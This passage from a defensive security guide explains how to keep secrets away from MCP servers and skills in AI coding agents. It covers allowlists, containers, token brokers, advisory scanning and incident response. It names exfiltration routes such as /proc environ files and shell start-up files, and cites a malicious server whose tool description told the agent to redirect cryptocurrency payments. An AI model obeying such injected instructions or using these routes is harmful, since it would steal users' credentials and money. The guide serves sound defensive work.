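Both methods require the secret to be in the host's environment. If a team using Claude Code moves its tokens there from `.mcp.json`, the file no longer exposes them, but every other server inherits them too unless `CLAUDE_CODE_MCP_ALLOWLIST_ENV` is on.

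Claude Code's `.claude/settings.json` can also hold variables, and teams commit that file too, so it needs the same care. Personal values belong in `.claude/settings.local.json`. Claude Code configures Git to ignore this file when it saves a setting there, but someone who creates the file by hand has to do that themselves.

References also create a risk when someone else writes the configuration. An entry in a stranger's repository could assign `${AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY}` to a variable with a harmless name such as `CACHE_ID`. The allowlist would not stop this, because the entry references the secret explicitly. Claude Code doesn't start a project's servers until the user approves them, so the time to read every reference in the file, including any in the command's arguments, is before approval.

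### Variables that skills declare

A host can't give each skill a separate environment, so Hermes relies on the declarations mentioned earlier. The weather skill's declaration would stand at the top of its SKILL.md and look like this:

```yaml
required_environment_variables:
  - name: WEATHER_API_KEY
    prompt: Weather API key
```

When the agent loads the skill, Hermes checks which of the declared variables have a value and lets those through its filters without manual configuration. A skill can declare any variable name, so if the user already has a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, declaring that name is enough to let it through. Hermes blocks only its own credentials, such as the keys for model providers and the tokens for messaging apps.

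How much a declaration changes depends on where the agent runs its commands:

| Where the code runs | Without a declaration | With a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Local terminal | Most variables already pass | Little changes |
| `execute_code` | Only names with safe prefixes pass | The declared variable passes |
| Docker container | No variables from the host pass | The declared variable passes |
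| MCP server | The short list and the server's `env` section | Nothing changes |

Declarations therefore matter most to users who run their agent in a container, because loading a skill can let in secrets that they may believe are kept out. The variable also becomes available to the terminal and `execute_code` in general, not only to the skill that declared it, so a second skill's script could also read the weather key.

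A reviewer should therefore read the declaration along with the scan's findings, and again at each update. If a new version of the weather skill adds `DATABASE_URL` to the list, the addition needs an explanation before anyone installs the update. The same check applies to `terminal.env_passthrough` and `docker_forward_env`, where users list variables themselves, because old entries keep exposing secrets after the task that needed them is over.

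### Starting the whole host with fewer secrets

Filtering the variables that each server receives does not protect secrets from plugins and hooks that run inside the host's own process. A user can keep secrets from these plugins and hooks by starting the host without those secrets in its environment. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a wrapper that launches Claude Code from a clean environment, so that the agent never inherits cloud keys or GitHub tokens from the shell. This is the first of the project's four layers of defence.

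Bernstein, a program that launches several coding agents, also gives each agent only the environment variables on that agent's allowlist. Claude Code gets `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, Codex gets three OpenAI variables, and an agent of an unknown type gets no API keys. No agent gets variables such as `DATABASE_URL` and `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` unless the user adds them.

Someone who doesn't want another tool can get much of this with one command:

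```
env -i HOME="$HOME" USER="$USER" PATH="$PATH" TERM="$TERM" LANG="$LANG" claude
```

Claude Code then has to use a saved login because its environment has no API key. Commands the agent runs may still pick up secrets if they start a shell that rereads the user's start-up file. Moving the `export` lines to a separate file, loaded only for the work that needs them, solves this for every program on the machine.

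Starting the host with a clean environment helps, but the variables passed to each server still need filtering. The host usually needs at least one secret, such as the key for its model provider, and without the filter every server would inherit it.

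## Limiting what a server can still reach, and responding to a compromise

After the host trims the environment variables, the GitHub server from the earlier example receives only one secret, its own token. But it still runs under the user's account, so its code can open any file the user can.

### Routes that remain

The home directory usually holds more secrets than the environment. SSH keys are in `~/.ssh`, cloud credentials in `~/.aws`, and the login for Codex in `~/.codex/auth.json`. The host's configuration file may contain the tokens for all the other servers. Doppler's *How to secure MCP servers for AI agents* (2026) cites a count of 24,008 secrets exposed in such files, though Doppler sells a product for storing secrets elsewhere. The shell's start-up file contains the `export` lines that set environment variables, so a server that never received `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` can still read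 it from `~/.zshrc`.

Servers without malicious code can expose these files too. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 150 cases in which a crafted request made a local MCP server access files outside its intended scope, usually returning their contents to the agent. Anthropic's Git server had such a flaw, which could expose SSH keys, until version 2026.1.14. In 38 of the 150 cases, the request got past a file-path check the developers had written. The researchers assumed that the agent would make the harmful request, so they measured what the servers allow, not how often an attack would succeed.

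On Linux, a server can often read the variables that the filter withheld. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), the file `/proc/<pid>/environ` contains the environment a process had when its program started. Under the rule in Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, another process can normally read this file if both processes have the same user and group, as a host and its MCP servers usually do. If the user starts Hermes from the shell with nine secrets, the GitHub server receives one of them but may find all nine in its parent's file. Deleting a variable inside the running host doesn't change that file.

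A program can, however, mark itself so that ordinary processes can't read the file containing its environment variables, and some Linux security modules block access to it. Yama, a common module, doesn't block it by default, because its default setting restricts only more intrusive operations such as attaching a debugger. Chi writes in *Where Do MCP Server Secrets Actually Live?* that "any local user" can read another process's variables on most Linux systems. The manual's rule is narrower, so a separate user account is a real barrier.

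The server can also connect to any address, including other machines on the office network. On a cloud machine, it may reach the metadata service, which can issue temporary credentials for the cloud account. Hermes blocks its own web tools from reaching that service, but Nous Research recommends blocking it at the network as well.

Finally, the server can still reach its token and the data it handles. A GitHub server needs to read private code, and a malicious one can copy that code without accessing anything else. The Postmark theft worked this way.

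The variable filter doesn't affect plugins, which, as Nous Research warns, can read even credentials that exist only in the agent's memory.

### What Hermes treats as a boundary

In its security policy, Nous Research says that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system". It calls the approval prompts, the redaction of secrets and Skills Guard useful but doesn't count them as boundaries, because each one judges text that an attacker may have influenced. It says the variable filter reduces casual theft but "is not containment". Nous Research treats a bypass of Skills Guard as an ordinary bug, and an escape from operating-system isolation as a security vulnerability.

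Hermes supports two forms of isolation. Terminal-backend isolation runs the agent's shell commands and file tools in a container, on a remote machine or in a cloud sandbox, but MCP servers, plugins, hooks and the `execute_code` tool still run on the user's machine. Whole-process wrapping puts the agent and everything it starts, including MCP servers, inside one sandbox.

Setting `terminal.backend: docker` makes Hermes run shell commands in a container, but MCP servers keep all the access they had before. Hermes also stops asking before dangerous commands, since the container protects the machine from them. Similarly, Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, while local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access.

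Nous Research recommends whole-process wrapping for anyone whose agent reads the open web, incoming email or replies from untrusted MCP servers. The user can do this by running Hermes in its official Docker image or in NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox. But a single sandbox doesn't separate the programs inside it. A server that runs in the agent's container under the same account can probably still read the agent's files and start-up variables. Wrapping protects the rest of the computer, but protecting the agent's keys from a server requires confining that server separately.

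### Further limits, from least effort to most

#### Narrow, short-lived tokens

A static API key works for anyone who holds it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. The easiest measure is therefore to make each token less useful to a thief. A GitHub token, for example, can be limited to reading one repository and set to expire after a week.

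An expiring, read-only token limited to specific repositories can still be stolen, but the thief can't use it to change code or open other repositories, and loses access when it expires. However, any request outside the token's scope fails, and someone has to renew the token. Users often respond to the first failure by granting every permission, when adding the missing one would be enough.

Each server should have its own token. If the GitHub server shares a token with the user's terminal, revoking that token in an emergency also breaks the terminal's access. Doppler makes the same argument for agents that share a key.

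#### A separate user account

A server that runs under its own account on the same machine can't read the user's files, provided that the home directory is closed to other accounts (`chmod 700 ~` does this). On Linux, it also fails the user check for `/proc/<pid>/environ`, so it can't read the environment variables of the user's processes there. It can still use the network and the token.

A server that needs the user's project files will stop working until the user gives the new account access to the project folder. The host also has to start the server through a tool such as `sudo`, which drops most environment variables by default, so the `sudo` rule must preserve the one that holds the token.

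#### A container without the home directory

A container gives the server its own file system and, by default, its own view of running processes. This Hermes entry starts the GitHub server with Docker. The image name is made up, and the digest pins the image's contents.

```yaml
mcp_servers:
  github:
    command: "docker"
    args: ["run", "--rm", "-i", "--read-only", "--tmpfs", "/tmp",
           "--cap-drop", "ALL", "--security-opt", "no-new-privileges",
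           "-e", "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN",
           "example/github-server@sha256:..."]
    env:
      GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN: "ghp_..."
```

The `-i` option keeps standard input open for the protocol messages, and `-e` passes the token into the container by name. The entry shares no folder, so the server can't read the home directory. The file-search server needs one folder, which the user can share read-only with `-v /home/ana/notes:/data:ro`.

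In all 150 of Huang and colleagues' confirmed cases, a sandbox stopped the harmful request while a normal one still worked. The researchers counted a case as confirmed only if the sandbox had contained it, so the results show that such limits can contain these flaws without breaking the server, but not how often they fail.

Containers slow servers down only a little. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) ran five servers with and without a container. The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to start-up time and less than a millisecond to each later operation.

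When a server fails in a container, the cause is usually a file or address it can't reach. It can't open a project that the user hasn't shared, and `localhost` now refers to the container instead of the user's machine. Some users fix this by sharing their whole home directory, which undoes the protection. Sharing the Docker socket, the file through which programs control Docker, is even worse, because a server with access to it can start a new container that has the host's entire file system (*MCP-38*, 2026).

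#### A list of permitted network destinations

The container above can still connect to any address. A server that doesn't need a network, such as the file-search or time-zone server, should run without one, which in Docker means adding `--network none`. Most servers can't run this way. In an automated analysis of 296 popular ones, Bühler and colleagues found that 83% needed outgoing connections and 74% needed to read files.

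A server that needs the network can be limited to a list of allowed addresses. Bühler and colleagues tested network and file restrictions on a server they had written to steal an SSH key. Without restrictions, it sent the key out. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With file access restricted too, it couldn't read the key. Restricting file access is safer than blocking the network, because a server that has read a key can still put it in a reply to the agent, which may be able to send it on.

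In a further test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections, the system of containers and permitted addresses stopped eight completely and one in part. One that got through had instructions in its tool description for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another server's tool, and a container can't prevent that.

The list of permitted addresses also fails when the attacker uses one of them. The worm in Postman's server published stolen credentials on GitHub, which a server that works with GitHub has to be able to reach. A narrow token doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can upload to GitHub with their own token.

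Address lists can also block servers that download their packages at start-up. gradion-ai, which makes a coding agent, shows how to wrap an MCP server with Anthropic's `srt` tool. Because the example uses `npx`, it has to allow access to the npm registry and let the server write to `~/.npm`. A server installed in advance from a lockfile needs neither permission. Bühler and colleagues' system avoids the problem by installing the package inside the container before the address rules take effect, so an install script could send out anything already in the container, possibly including the token.

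The sandbox itself may have faults. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in `srt` before version 0.0.16. If the user permitted no addresses at all, the tool didn't properly enforce the network block, so the strictest setting was the one that failed. It is worth testing the rules with a harmless request to an address that isn't on the list:

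```
srt --settings github.json curl https://example.com
```

This should fail. The user should then check that the server can still do its job.

#### A broker that holds the key

A broker is a separate program that makes authenticated requests on the server's behalf. When the server requests a GitHub page, the broker adds the token, forwards the request and returns only the reply. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents in healthcare, with a broker that also limits the rate, size and destination of requests.

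NVIDIA's *Providers* explains that programs in an OpenShell sandbox see a placeholder in `GITHUB_TOKEN` instead of the token. When a program sends a request containing the placeholder, a proxy outside the program's control replaces it with the real value, but only if the request goes to an address tied to that credential. A request that sends the GitHub placeholder to `uploads.example.com` fails, even if the sandbox's network rules permit that address. OpenShell can also obtain temporary AWS credentials, so that the long-lived key stays out of the sandbox.

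A broker stops a malicious server from stealing the token, but the server can still use the token's access while it is running. If the token can delete repositories, the server can delete them through the broker. The token's permissions should therefore be as narrow as they would be without a broker.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. A request to GitHub succeeded although the calling code had no token, and the token didn't appear in the code's environment, in common credential files or at three outside test services. All 16 security checks passed, but none tested redirects, which might send a key to the wrong address. They rated the risk from tokens with too many permissions at 20 on a 25-point scale, and the broker reduced it only to 15.

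In the same test, a second connection failed because the broker put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the web address. OpenShell's proxy can't insert credentials into cookies or non-HTTP traffic, so a server that logs in to a database directly will usually need its real password. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker that also handles SSH. It includes a plan for testing the broker but no results yet.

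One person with a few servers can reasonably stop at narrow tokens and containers. A broker is worth the effort when a stolen key could do serious damage and the service can't issue a narrow or short-lived one.

### Checking for advisories automatically

Hermes checks some MCP servers against a malware database before launching them, but a server may then run for weeks, and the check will miss any report published during that time.

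Hermes also runs an advisory check on its own Python environment at every start. It compares the installed packages with Nous Research's list of known compromised versions, such as `mistralai` 2.4.6, which attackers poisoned in May 2026. If a package matches, `hermes doctor` shows the steps for removing it. The check doesn't cover npm packages or Python servers that have their own environments.

A daily job can cover the rest. This command uses Google's free `osv-scanner` to check every package in a server's lockfile against OSV:

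```
osv-scanner scan source --lockfile=/opt/mcp/github-server/package-lock.json
```

The command returns a non-zero exit code if it finds a problem or can't complete the scan, so the job should alert someone in either case. Skills have no lockfile, so someone has to search new reports for the skills' names.

An inventory makes those reports much quicker to act on. One line per server is enough:

| Server | Package and version | Secrets | Folders | Addresses |
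|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | `@example/github-server` 1.4.2 | `GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN` | None | `api.github.com` |
| File search | `@example/file-search` 2.0.1 | None | `~/notes`, read-only | None |

### Responding to a reported compromise

Suppose an advisory names a package that the user has installed. The following steps assume that the package ran with the user's permissions.

1. Find every copy and its version. Each host's configuration shows which servers it starts, but old copies may remain in project folders and in npm's cache. This command finds them without running anything:

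   ```
   find ~ /opt -path '*/node_modules/postmark-mcp/package.json' -exec grep -H '"version"' {} +
   ```

   In a team, someone should repeat the search on other people's machines and in automated builds.

2. Stop the server. Remove its entry from the configuration before closing the host, because some hosts restart a server that exits. Then check that no process from the package is still running. If the server was not confined, disconnect the machine from the network.

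3. Preserve the evidence. Copy the host's logs (`~/.hermes/logs/` in Hermes), its configuration, the lockfile and the package's own folder to a place where nobody will run them. The local copy may be the only one left, since registries delete malicious releases. The service's own records matter too, because GitHub's log can show what someone did with a stolen token. Errico and colleagues also recommend suspending the affected agent sessions and notifying the people who used them.

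4. Revoke every secret that the server could read, starting with the most powerful. Do this from another machine, because malware on the affected one could read the replacements. Creating a new key is not enough if the old one still works.

5. Look for anything the package added. It may have put a new MCP server in the configuration, a hook in `~/.hermes/hooks/`, a scheduled job, or a line in the shell's start-up file. The hooks folder isn't on Hermes's list of protected paths. Project folders, SSH keys registered with GitHub and any npm packages that the user publishes need checking as well.

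6. Reinstall. If the server ran in a well-confined container, deleting the container and its image is usually enough. If malicious code ran without confinement, the safe course is to reinstall the operating system and restore documents from a backup made before the infection. A clean release of the package then has to go through the same checks as a new one.

### How long the revocation list is

The developer in the earlier example had nine secrets in the shell. Suppose the GitHub server turns out to be malicious:

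| Setup | Secrets the server could have read |
|---|---|
| Full inheritance, no confinement | All nine, and any in the user's files |
| Allowlist, no confinement | One from its own environment, and possibly the rest through the host's process or the user's files |
| Allowlist, container without the home directory | One |
| Broker, container without the home directory | None, but it could use the GitHub token's access |

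With the allowlist and the container, only the GitHub token needs replacing. If each replacement takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), the work falls from three hours to 20 minutes.

Without confinement, the allowlist shortens the list of secrets presumed leaked only if a reliable analysis shows that the malware read nothing except its own environment. That analysis must cover the exact version installed and anything it downloaded later. Until then, the developer should assume that all nine secrets have leaked, along with the SSH keys and saved logins. The allowlist still helps to set priorities. The GitHub token comes first because it is the only secret the server certainly had.
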